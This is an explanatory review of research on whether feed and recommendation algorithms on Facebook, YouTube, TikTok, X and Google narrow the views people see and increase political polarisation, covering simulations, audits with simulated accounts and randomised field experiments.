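| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary planner earned the most engagement, but its users ended up with items that their earlier selves would have found worthless. The short-sighted recommender moved people in the same direction, though less far. The third recommender did well in the last two columns because the researchers trained it on those measures, but it earned about 30% less engagement than the ordinary planner. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which steering users would increase engagement, and they say that not every real setting is like that.

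They call the changes that happen under a random feed "natural", using that feed to approximate having no recommender. But a random feed also influences people. Under the drift rule above, a feed that is half A and half B would move the user's taste from 0.55 to about 0.52 in ten rounds. Ashton and Franklin call the idea of penalising the wrong kind of change promising but its execution "lacking", because some users welcome the changes a feed causes. For example, someone who joins a video site to get into opera wants their tastes to change.

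Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender must learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. A guilty pleasure, for example, is something a person likes but would rather not like. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, and a feed based only on current tastes would never suggest a mushroom recipe. They suggest that a recommender could ask before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers about what is coming. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them correct it.

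Meta-preferences resemble the reflective preferences discussed earlier and have a similar weakness. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might change these too, which would make its other changes to users' preferences look legitimate. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but don't know how easy they would be to change. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak wish to have different tastes should not automatically override a strong taste.

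Political distrust is a harder case than mushrooms. Ben might be sorry to learn that he had never heard the shopkeepers' side and ask for more of it. Carla thinks she is right to distrust the shopkeepers and would be annoyed if her feed tried to make her less distrustful, so asking her what she would like to want would not get her out of the filter bubble.

### Sorting without an algorithm

People can also end up surrounded by people like themselves when no algorithm filters what they see and nobody wants a uniform environment. Törnberg (2026), in *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, adapts the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. In that model, neighbourhoods separate almost completely even if residents ask only that about 30% of their neighbours be like them.

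Törnberg simulates 2,000 people spread at random over 20 online communities. Each person holds one of two opinions and never changes it. From time to time, a person encounters ten random members of their community and leaves if too few of them agree. Those who leave move to a randomly chosen community. Even when people leave only if fewer than two of the ten agree with them, the communities end up almost completely sorted by opinion.

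The binomial formula shows why. In an evenly split community, the chance of meeting at most one like-minded person among ten is 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1%. Small imbalances then change the odds for the two groups in opposite directions:

| Split in the community | Chance that a minority member leaves | Chance that a majority member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 40–60 | 4.6% | 0.17% |
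| 30–70 | 14.9% | 0.014% |

When a few more people of one opinion happen to leave, those who remain become more likely to leave too, and the departures speed up.

Personalisation can slow this process. Törnberg added a filter that ensures some of the people a user encounters are like-minded, and sorting fell sharply. If the filter guarantees one like-minded person among the ten, the chance of leaving an evenly split community drops from 1.1% to 0.2%. If it guarantees two, nobody has a reason to leave. People see their community as slightly more like-minded than it is, but the community stays mixed, so they meet more disagreement than they would without the filter.

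The filter works this well partly because these users need so few people to agree with them. If they left whenever three or fewer of the ten agreed with them, one guaranteed ally would cut their chance of leaving only from 17% to 9%. The model also fits groups that people join and leave, such as forums, better than a feed assembled from millions of accounts.

Törnberg checked the central assumption against comments from 2008 to 2015 in r/MensRights, a Reddit forum that became more uniform over that period. Among users whose language was closest to the forum's average, 13.5% stopped posting for at least six months, compared with 20.0% of those furthest from it. That fits the model, but unusual language may reflect a different topic or style rather than disagreement, and users may stop posting because they lose interest in Reddit.

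### Contact as the cause

Pariser and Sunstein both assume that hearing from the other side moderates people. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) tested this on American Twitter users in late 2017. The researchers offered a random group of Democrats and Republicans $11 to follow an automated account for a month. Each day it reposted 24 messages from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. Participants didn't know in advance that the messages would come from the other side.

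Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy views. For the 53 who answered every weekly question about the messages correctly, the estimated shift was 0.60 points. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Bail and colleagues could not tell why this happened. The messages came mostly from prominent partisans, who are more extreme than ordinary voters, and seeing more politics of any kind might have had the same effect. Later results point the other way. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from opposing outlets reduced affective polarisation, and *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found that such material rarely backfired. The two field experiments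 don't strictly conflict, since people can like their opponents a little more without moving towards their policies. But together the findings make it unsafe to assume that exposure to opposing views usually drives people further from them.

If opposing opinions do repel people, the filter-bubble critique's remedy of showing people more of them would increase polarisation. Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, simulates people with opinions between −1 and 1. They move towards opinions less than 0.3 away, ignore those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move away from any that differ by 0.9 or more. Araújo compares a feed that favours similar opinions, one that favours controversy and a neutral one that ignores opinions. On a scale where 1 means that everyone is at one extreme or the other, polarisation reached 0.66 with the like-minded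 feed, 0.89 with the controversial one and 0.98 with the neutral one, even though nobody using the neutral feed was in an echo chamber.

The difference arises because the neutral feed shows people more posts that repel them. Once there are two camps, at −0.6 and 0.6, half the posts in a neutral feed come from the opposing camp, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the like-minded feed. By Araújo's formula, the camps take about 400 times as long to reach the extremes with the like-minded feed, but they still move towards them. When Araújo switched repulsion off, the neutral feed instead brought people together, while the like-minded feed kept them in separate clusters. Studies that followed people's social networks over time offer some support for repulsion, while controlled laboratory experiments have found little sign of it.

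Contact could also divide people without repelling anyone. Törnberg argued in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) that digital media polarise by connecting people who live far apart. In the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), he gives the example of a Mississippi Republican, who may have more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican. When people deal mostly with their neighbours, their ties cut across party lines. Supporters of rival parties may go to the same church or follow the same football team, which leaves some room for respect.

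Online, people meet others from everywhere, and party becomes the identity they share across places. Tastes and beliefs that used to vary by region align with party, until the sports team someone supports indicates how they vote. In Törnberg's model, this happens even if each conversation brings two people's views closer together. A recommender could contribute by showing users posts from far outside their own circle, as X's does, even if it picked them evenly from both parties. Adding posts by Oregon Democrats to a Mississippi Republican's feed would increase his exposure to the other party, but it wouldn't restore what he had in common with Democrats in his own neighborhood.

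## Do recommenders narrow the range of views people see?

Suppose Ben's neighbour Dina has also read nothing by the shopkeepers who oppose the bypass. Her recommender may rank their posts so low that she never reaches them, she may follow nobody who shares them, or she may see them in her feed every day and scroll past. A list of the articles she has read would look the same in all three cases.

These causes also affect one another, because the recommender learns from what Dina scrolls past, and the platform may have suggested half the accounts she follows. To work out what the algorithm contributes, researchers have to compare her feed with what she would have seen without it. Nobody can observe that, so each study uses a substitute, such as everything her friends posted, a chronological feed, or the videos a real person went on to watch. The results depend a good deal on which substitute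 a study uses.

### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), who worked at Facebook, tried to separate the causes in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*. They studied 10.1 million American users who gave their political leaning on their profiles, and 226,000 news stories about politics, world affairs and similar subjects. They scored each story by the average leaning of the people who shared it, so a story shared mostly by conservatives counted as cross-cutting for a liberal regardless of its content.

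They then compared the stories that users' friends shared with those that appeared on users' screens and those that users clicked. Their post for Facebook's research site, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), gives the share of cross-cutting stories at each stage:

| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Stories from randomly chosen users | 45% | 40% |
| Stories friends shared | 23% | 34% |
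| Stories that appeared in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Stories users clicked | 20% | 29% |

Friends made the largest difference, especially for liberals, while ranking reduced the share of cross-cutting stories by only about one percentage point. The figures for friends are one point higher in the journal article, and since that discrepancy is as large as the effect of ranking, relative figures are more informative. Cross-cutting stories that friends had shared were 8% less likely than like-minded ones to reach a liberal's feed and 5% less likely to reach a conservative's. Liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story in their feed than on a like-minded one, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

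Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited exposure more than the algorithm did. This fits their figures for conservatives, but for liberals the algorithm had a slightly larger effect than clicks. They also adjusted the click figures for position, because people click less on stories further down the feed. If the algorithm moved a cross-cutting story from second place to twentieth and the user scrolled that far, they counted the story as seen and did not attribute the lost click to the algorithm.

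Only 9% of American Facebook users stated their political leaning, and they may care more about politics than other users. Users' friend lists are also not purely their own choice, since Facebook suggests people to add. Messing later acknowledged that the paper's conclusion did not account for these suggestions.

### Counting by website or by story

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise for the 2020 US election in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, using aggregated data on 208 million users. They compared the political news users could have seen with what they did see and what they engaged with. Meta's employees ran the analyses on the raw data and an independent observer documented the arrangement, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary by CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina.

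Liberals and conservatives saw largely different news, and the separation grew at each stage. The researchers also found a substantial body of news that only conservatives read, with no liberal equivalent. It contained most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had identified as misinformation.

Liberals and conservatives were more separated in what they saw than in what was available to them, which looks like the effect of a filter bubble. Messing, who had left Facebook by then, disputes this in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* because of how segregation is measured. The usual index takes the average conservative share of the audience for what conservatives see and subtracts the average conservative share for what liberals see. It is 0 if both groups see the same things and 1 if they see nothing in common.

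Suppose a conservative's friends share ten stories that only conservatives read, five from a conservative news site and five from a large video site. A liberal's friends share ten stories that only liberals read, five from a liberal news site and five from the same video site. The index is 1 when counted by story but 0.5 when counted by website, because the video site's audience is half conservative and half liberal. If the algorithm drops every link to the video site, the website index rises to 1, although neither person's news has become more one-sided.

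Messing points out that in González-Bailón and colleagues' data, ranking increased segregation measured by website but not by story. Measured by story, ranking made posts from users and pages slightly more segregated and posts from Facebook groups less so, and on average these effects cancelled out. Messing has an interest in defending his earlier paper, but González-Bailón and colleagues also say that measuring by website probably understates segregation. Measuring by story therefore weakens the case against the algorithm, but it also shows that liberals and conservatives read even more different news than the website figures suggest.

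Messing also draws on a related experiment by Guess and colleagues, which gave some users a chronological feed instead. Compared with that feed, Facebook's ranking showed people larger shares of posts from both like-minded and cross-cutting sources, and a smaller share from moderate and mixed sources. Among political posts alone, the ranking showed fewer from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did.

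### What Google shows and what people click

A user's query may also cause one-sided search results. Someone who searches for "bypass corruption" will get different pages from someone who searches for "bypass benefits", even if Google treats both users identically.

In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson and colleagues studied American users in 2018 and 2020, distinguishing the results Google displayed from the ones people clicked and the news they read overall. The differences between the results that partisan groups saw were small and inconsistent, and people's queries, ages and other characteristics explained some of them. In 2018, for example, participants over 65 saw more right-leaning news than those under 25.

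People's behaviour differed more by partisanship. Right-leaning partisans were more likely than independents to click through to right-leaning sources, even after accounting for what they searched for. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans also read more news from their own side overall than independents did.

Google may even bring readers of different views to the same sites. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how much each news site's visitors varied on it. The average variance was 3.59 for visits through Google Search and 2.92 for other visits. This is weaker evidence than the search results themselves, because a site with a mixed audience can still give each reader one-sided stories, as the example of the video site shows.

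### Copying real viewers on YouTube

Earlier studies of YouTube took two main approaches, and neither could isolate the algorithm's effect. Some tracked what real viewers watched but not what YouTube had offered them. Others had bots or volunteers follow YouTube's suggestions and found that the suggestions were ideologically biased. These studies did not show what the same viewer would have chosen without the suggestions, which might have been even more biased.

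In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues combined the approaches. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these, 32 consisted almost entirely of centrist news, and the other 93 included varying amounts of far-right material.

For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, each from its own account, so YouTube had the same data about all four. After that, one bot watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched, and another always clicked the top recommendation in the sidebar. The other two picked at random, one from the top 30 videos in the sidebar and the other from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated the runs because YouTube does not recommend exactly the same videos to identical accounts.

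They scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. They then took the average score for the bot that copied the person and subtracted the average for a bot that followed recommendations. If the person's later videos averaged 0.15 to the right and the recommended ones averaged 0.05, the difference of 0.10 would measure how much further right the person went than YouTube's recommendations would have led them.

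On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was small for centrists and wider for people who had watched more far-right material. Figures in the 2023 preprint imply that 20 extra far-right videos among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.04 to 0.06, or half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. A similar experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. People who had just watched several far-right videos in quick succession also then watched more partisan material than the bots did. The researchers infer that such a burst reflects a change in what the person wants, not an overreaction by the algorithm.

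A further experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right user's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. Starting with 120 videos from the far-right user's history instead of 30 slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

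This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube was still drawing ordinary viewers towards extremes in 2023. It doesn't show whether YouTube did so earlier. The company changed its algorithm in 2019 and said that this cut viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%, and researchers cannot rebuild the old version to test it. The results also don't cover other sites. They come from desktop viewing, which may differ from viewing on phones, and the bots packed months of activity into two or three days.

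The comparison also treats the real person's later viewing as what that person preferred, even though they chose those videos on a site full of recommendations, perhaps after years of following them. If YouTube's recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos in 2017, the experiment would count that taste as the viewer's own.

### One-sided accounts on TikTok

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok steers people further into divisive subjects. They ran 68 simulated accounts, most in September 2025 and a few in January 2026. Most accounts simulated an interest in one side of a dispute over flat-earth theories, vaccines, climate change or US politics, and also in cooking, which served as a neutral topic.

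Each account first searched for videos that suited its interests and watched at least 25 of them. After waiting a day, it spent up to about an hour a day on TikTok's personalised "For You" page, usually for 15 days. An AI model used each video's description and transcript to judge whether the video matched the account's interests. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two.

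When accounts started with both cooking and a divisive topic, cooking soon dominated. A second group of accounts started with only the divisive topic but still watched cooking videos when they appeared. Over the whole period, the eight accounts interested in US politics received 5,117 political videos, which soon made up 60% to 80% of their feeds. The eight flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their topic, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate accounts only six. Cooking took over most of the rest of these feeds, so they narrowed towards cooking rather than the divisive topic.

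Political accounts that watched videos from only one side received mostly that side and occasional videos from the other, and the balance did not shift further over time. These accounts had signalled in every available way that they wanted one side, so the result shows only that TikTok will give a mostly one-sided feed to users who signal that they want one. The study did not compare these feeds with one that ignored the accounts' behaviour, so it can't show how much of the one-sidedness the algorithm added.

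The result for four accounts that watched both sides of US politics is more troubling. The political videos they were shown went from about 85% left-leaning at the start to 90% at the end, when the study's balance score is converted to percentages. Pecher and colleagues suggest that current events and the popularity of particular videos may have contributed to this tilt. Audits they cite from the 2024 US election found TikTok favouring right-leaning videos, so the direction of any tilt may change quickly.

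### Two feeds on X

X users can switch between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, which makes the two easy to compare. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They invented 14 people, based on census data and a survey of Americans' political types, and gave each of them 80 accounts. They used an AI model, GPT-4o, to read each post and decide whether that person would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The 1,120 accounts browsed both feeds from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November.

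| | Share of the Following feed | Relative change in For You, left-leaning accounts | Relative change in For You, right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning posts | 14.9% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning posts | 6.5% | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |

Across all accounts (the first column), right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed and about 18.4% of the For You feed. For right-leaning accounts, this fits the idea of a filter bubble, because the algorithm showed them more posts from their own side and fewer from the other. But left-leaning accounts also saw more posts from the other side with the algorithm than without it, so the political tilt in their feeds was not towards their own views. This extra contact with opposing views was not necessarily better contact, since Milli and colleagues had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured hostile political posts.

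Morosini and colleagues also changed the apparent age, sex or location of some accounts while keeping their behaviour rules the same. This had no clear effect on average, though the effects varied between the invented people.

The For You feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of X's choice of posts to consider from the effect of its ranking. X also influenced the Following feed, because each simulated user chose whom to follow from a page of accounts that X suggested. The study covers the weeks around a Republican victory, when right-leaning posts may have been unusually popular. X has since changed its ranking.

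### What simulated accounts miss

Simulated accounts let researchers change one thing at a time, which is hard to do with real people. But the TikTok and X accounts were all new, with no existing friends or click history. A platform may show new users more variety while it learns what they like, and if bubbles take years to form, two or three weeks may be too short to see one.

Simulated users are also unusually consistent. The TikTok accounts had no wishes apart from the rules that decided what they watched, so their viewing could not differ from what they wanted, as Pariser's clicks did. They also didn't get bored or watch a rival party's video because a relative had sent it.

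Using an AI model to make the decisions adds variety, but the model may misrepresent how a conservative pensioner behaves. Morosini and colleagues also instructed it to respond to at least one post in every five, to give X enough information to work with. Someone who reads posts but never likes any might get a different feed.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues avoided some of these problems by copying real viewing histories, but hardly anyone then takes the top recommendation 60 times in a row. Real viewers choose among the recommendations. Suppose a sidebar contains 29 moderate videos and one far-right video. A bot that picks at random will nearly always watch a moderate one, whereas a committed far-right viewer may pick the far-right one every time. The recommendations are moderate on average, but they still help that viewer find more far-right videos.

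### Why reviews find conflicting results

Researchers also disagree because they measure different things. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 studies published up to the end of 2023. It classed 76 as supporting the existence or effects of echo chambers on social media, 27 as mixed and 26 as offering little or no support.

This count is a poor guide to how many people live in echo chambers. Most of the studies (85) analysed records of online activity. Typically, researchers collected likes, retweets or follows, drew a network of who was connected to whom, and looked for clusters of similar users. These studies tended to find echo chambers. The 20 surveys tended not to find them, and mostly asked people about their use of social media in general or about all their sources of news, including newspapers and television.

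Someone might retweet only her own party but read posts from both parties and watch the evening news. A study of retweets would place her in an echo chamber, while a survey of her news sources would not. Both could be accurate, but only the survey measures the range of views she sees. Results can also differ between networks on the same platform. Hartmann and colleagues cite research on Catalan politicians that found separate camps in one of their Twitter networks but not in their retweets. They also cite a study of the Chinese platform Weibo in which retweeting divided people while commenting brought them together.

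How researchers sort people into political sides also affects the results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* used a Facebook model that scored every adult American user from 0 for left-leaning to 1 for right-leaning. The study classed everyone above 0.5 as conservative and everyone else as liberal. Users at 0.49 and 0.51 might have almost the same opinions, but the same post could count as cross-cutting for one and like-minded for the other.

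The review's selection of studies may favour those that find echo chambers. Hartmann and colleagues searched for studies that used the terms "echo chamber" or "filter bubble", and left out "content exposure" and "selective exposure" because these produced too many results. They also say that studies which find no echo chamber may be harder to publish. The studies they reviewed focus heavily on the United States, Twitter and Facebook, partly because those two companies used to make data easier to obtain. Only seven of the studies used activity data to compare platforms.

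### How common are enclosed feeds?

Feeds with no news from the other side appear to be rare. In the 2015 Facebook data, a quarter of users who stated their politics had fewer than 9% of their politically identified friends on the other side. But among users whose friends had shared at least one story from each side, 96% saw at least one story from the other side in their feed. One story in six months is weak evidence of regular exposure, so the average shares of 22% and 33% are better evidence that most of these users regularly saw some news from the other side.

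Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that only 1.12% of the YouTube histories they sampled were heavily far-right, while about 66% were almost entirely centrist. That small percentage is still a lot of people, but the study suggests that they mainly chose such videos themselves. Google's results differed little between partisans. TikTok readily showed simulated users one side of American politics if they watched only that side, but nobody has shown how many real users watch this way.

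The evidence of enclosure is strongest for American conservatives. They had a large body of Facebook news to themselves in 2020, and X's algorithm narrowed the feeds of simulated right-leaning users in 2024. Hartmann and colleagues report that many studies around the 2016 election found a small echo-chamber effect among Republicans and none among Democrats. But conservatives are not more enclosed on every measure. In 2015, cross-cutting stories made up a larger share of conservatives' Facebook feeds than of liberals' feeds, and Messing notes that in 2020 the ranking showed conservatives more liberal content than their friends had shared.

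The platform's design probably matters too. Hartmann and colleagues cite several studies that found users see more varied views on Reddit than on Facebook, though some Reddit forums are exceptions. Hartmann and colleagues also found few studies of short-video platforms and little research on countries with more than two large parties.

Many people see little political news of any kind. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* combined surveys with web-browsing records from Europe and the United States and found that people read far less political news than other news. When they did read about politics, and especially when they spent longer on an article, they were much more likely to choose sources that matched their views. The narrowest news diets are therefore a problem mainly among people who follow politics closely. Dina may have missed the shopkeepers' arguments because she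 reads nothing about the bypass, which would mean she missed the developer's arguments too.

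## Do feed algorithms make people more polarised?

Someone can see a one-sided feed for years without becoming more extreme, so studies of exposure can't show whether feeds polarise people. The best evidence comes from experiments that give randomly chosen users a different feed and then ask them about politics. On Facebook, removing the algorithm or cutting the number of like-minded posts had no detectable effect on polarisation. On X, turning on the algorithm moved users' policy views to the right, and changing the number of hostile political posts changed how warmly people felt towards the other party. Most of these results are compatible because the experiments altered feeds in different ways.

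### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments took place during the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes how participants joined through invitations at the top of their feeds and agreed to answer up to five surveys. Meta changed the feeds of a randomly chosen group of participants from 24 September to 23 December. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the academics' independence.

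In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and Iyer reports that some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half, while the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of what people saw, compared with 53.7% under the algorithm.

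None of this significantly changed affective polarisation, disagreement over policy or political knowledge. Cunningham (2023), in an analysis of the Meta experiments, points out that the studies could reliably detect only effects of about 0.03 SD or more, so any true effect on affective polarisation was probably smaller than that, but not necessarily zero.

A second experiment tested the echo-chamber critique more directly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* had 23,377 participants. About half of them saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, with 92 on a typical day compared with 143 for the other participants. Sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap, and the share of posts from the opposing side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. The participants whose feeds changed partly resisted, since they became more likely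 to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

The researchers had chosen eight main measures of political attitudes in advance, including affective polarisation and how extreme people's views were. Seven of the estimated effects were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the eighth, which concerned votes and candidates, was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers also checked for effects on particular groups, such as strong partisans or people who had previously seen a lot of like-minded content, and none of the 272 estimates was significant.

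In a third experiment, some Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports a sample of 23,000 and says these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about current events (by 0.07 standard deviations, according to Cunningham's summary), but their polarisation did not change.

### Meta's emergency changes

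In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm while the experiments were running, to limit false claims about voter fraud. These changes altered the ordinary feed that Guess and colleagues were comparing with the chronological one, but Guess and colleagues did not report them in their paper. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day.

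This matters most for the claim that the algorithm protected people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had reduced such content by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological feed, roughly half the reported difference. The correction is probably smaller, because the drop covered only the last seven weeks. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

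Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues think this caveat does not go far enough, because the ranking system changed during the study. They also warn that a company could improve its algorithm while researchers are watching and change it back later. Some Facebook employees say the company dropped the emergency measures because it wanted to grow.

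Bagchi and colleagues measured exposure to misinformation, so their findings are only indirect evidence about polarisation. If untrustworthy posts make people more hostile, the emergency changes made the algorithmic feed less polarising than usual in the weeks when participants answered the post-election surveys. Switching to a chronological feed might then have reduced polarisation in a normal month, even though it did not in November 2020. This objection applies less to the like-minded experiment, because both of its groups used the algorithmic feed and the changes presumably affected both.

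Newer evidence from the same project gives little reason to think that earlier studies missed a large effect from misinformation. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes an experiment that removed sources of repeated falsehoods from people's feeds during the same election. Removing them did not measurably change what people believed.

### Filtering by ideology

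A chronological feed differs from an algorithmic one in many ways. If it contains fewer insults but more falsehoods, the effects on polarisation might cancel out. Two research teams tested ideological filtering alone by building their own recommenders and varying the political mix of the suggestions.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with just under 9,000 people on a site that looked like YouTube and showed real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, liberals began with a liberal video and conservatives with a conservative one, while moderates got one or the other at random, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, an account from CSSLab, one of the labs involved. Some participants then got recommendations that mostly matched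 the politics of the video they had just watched, while others got equal numbers from both sides. The fourth experiment imitated a "rabbit hole" by showing people a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos.

After watching for 23 minutes on average, participants answered questions about their policy views. The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect overall, although conservatives moved slightly to the right. Participants tended to pick videos that matched their views whichever recommendations they got. Liu and colleagues argue that people who blame algorithms for polarisation now bear the burden of proof. They do not rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable users. Most Americans have spent years hearing about guns, and 23 minutes is very little in comparison.

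*Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (Ludwig, Müller and colleagues, 2025) did find a small effect on polarisation, also after a single session. Its 1,786 German and 1,306 American participants read news articles about migration, repeatedly choosing one from six new suggestions. One recommender suggested articles that people of the same political leaning had liked in an earlier survey. A balanced version took half its suggestions from articles that people of other leanings had liked, and a third version suggested articles at random.

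Compared with random articles, the like-minded suggestions slightly increased ideological polarisation in both countries. For a reader at the exact political centre, the published estimates imply a shift of about 0.19 SD away from the middle position on migration. The effect was smaller among people with stronger views, and Ludwig and colleagues conclude that only moderates were affected. That conclusion is tentative, because the difference between moderates and everyone else was not statistically significant. Moderates may also have shifted more simply because they started further from the ends of the scale.

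Like-minded suggestions did not affect dislike of other parties in either country. In Germany, the balanced recommender reduced this dislike among moderates, by about 5.5 points out of 100 for a reader at the exact centre, but seems to have increased it among people with extreme views. The balanced recommender had no significant effect in the United States.

It is unclear why the balanced recommender worked for the German moderates. In most political groups, people who used it read nearly as many like-minded articles as people who used the like-minded recommender, because they picked those articles from the list. Left-wing Americans, for instance, read an average of 4.4 like-minded articles out of five with the balanced recommender and 4.5 with the like-minded one. Seeing the other side's headlines may have helped even when people did not read the articles.

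### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments all took away part of Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm from people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using an algorithm. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, because X users can choose between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

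Before the study, 1,206 of these people used the chronological feed and 3,759 used the algorithmic one. The study randomly assigned about half of each group to the other feed, so it tested the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

| | Chronological before, stayed | Chronological before, switched to algorithm | Algorithm before, stayed | Algorithm before, switched to chronological |
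|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.12 SD on an index of all the questions about policy and current politics. Switching the algorithm off changed the index by only 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain that result, since the switching-off comparison included three times as many people as the first.

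Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters). But the algorithm may have increased ideological polarisation by moving the two parties' supporters further apart on policy. The shift to the right seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, though the sample was too small to test differences between the parties reliably.

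The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, and several hundred did. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts by political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%) and fewer by news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%).

People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts by conservative accounts in those chronological feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. People who switched the algorithm off did not unfollow the accounts they had found through it.

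An invented example shows how this could hide an algorithm's influence. Suppose 10 out of every 100 posts in a user's chronological feed come from activists. The algorithm raises this to 20, and over several months the user follows some of the activists it suggests. When the user returns to the chronological feed, 18 out of every 100 posts come from activists. An experiment that switches the algorithm off compares 20 with 18 and finds little difference, even though the algorithm had doubled the number from 10 to 20.

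Experiments that only switch an algorithm off, such as the one by Guess and colleagues, therefore measure the effect it still has beyond that of the accounts people already follow. They can't show how much it has influenced people over the years, so it may have had an effect even if the experiment finds none.

Gauthier and colleagues think this could also explain why leaving a platform seems to have political effects, since people who leave no longer see the accounts they follow. They cite a 2018 experiment in which Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, which appeared to reduce polarisation. Cunningham is sceptical because the study's polarisation index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand the other party, and the answers will change when people stop using Facebook. Without that question, the effect was half as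 large and no longer significant. The two measures of affective polarisation showed no significant change.

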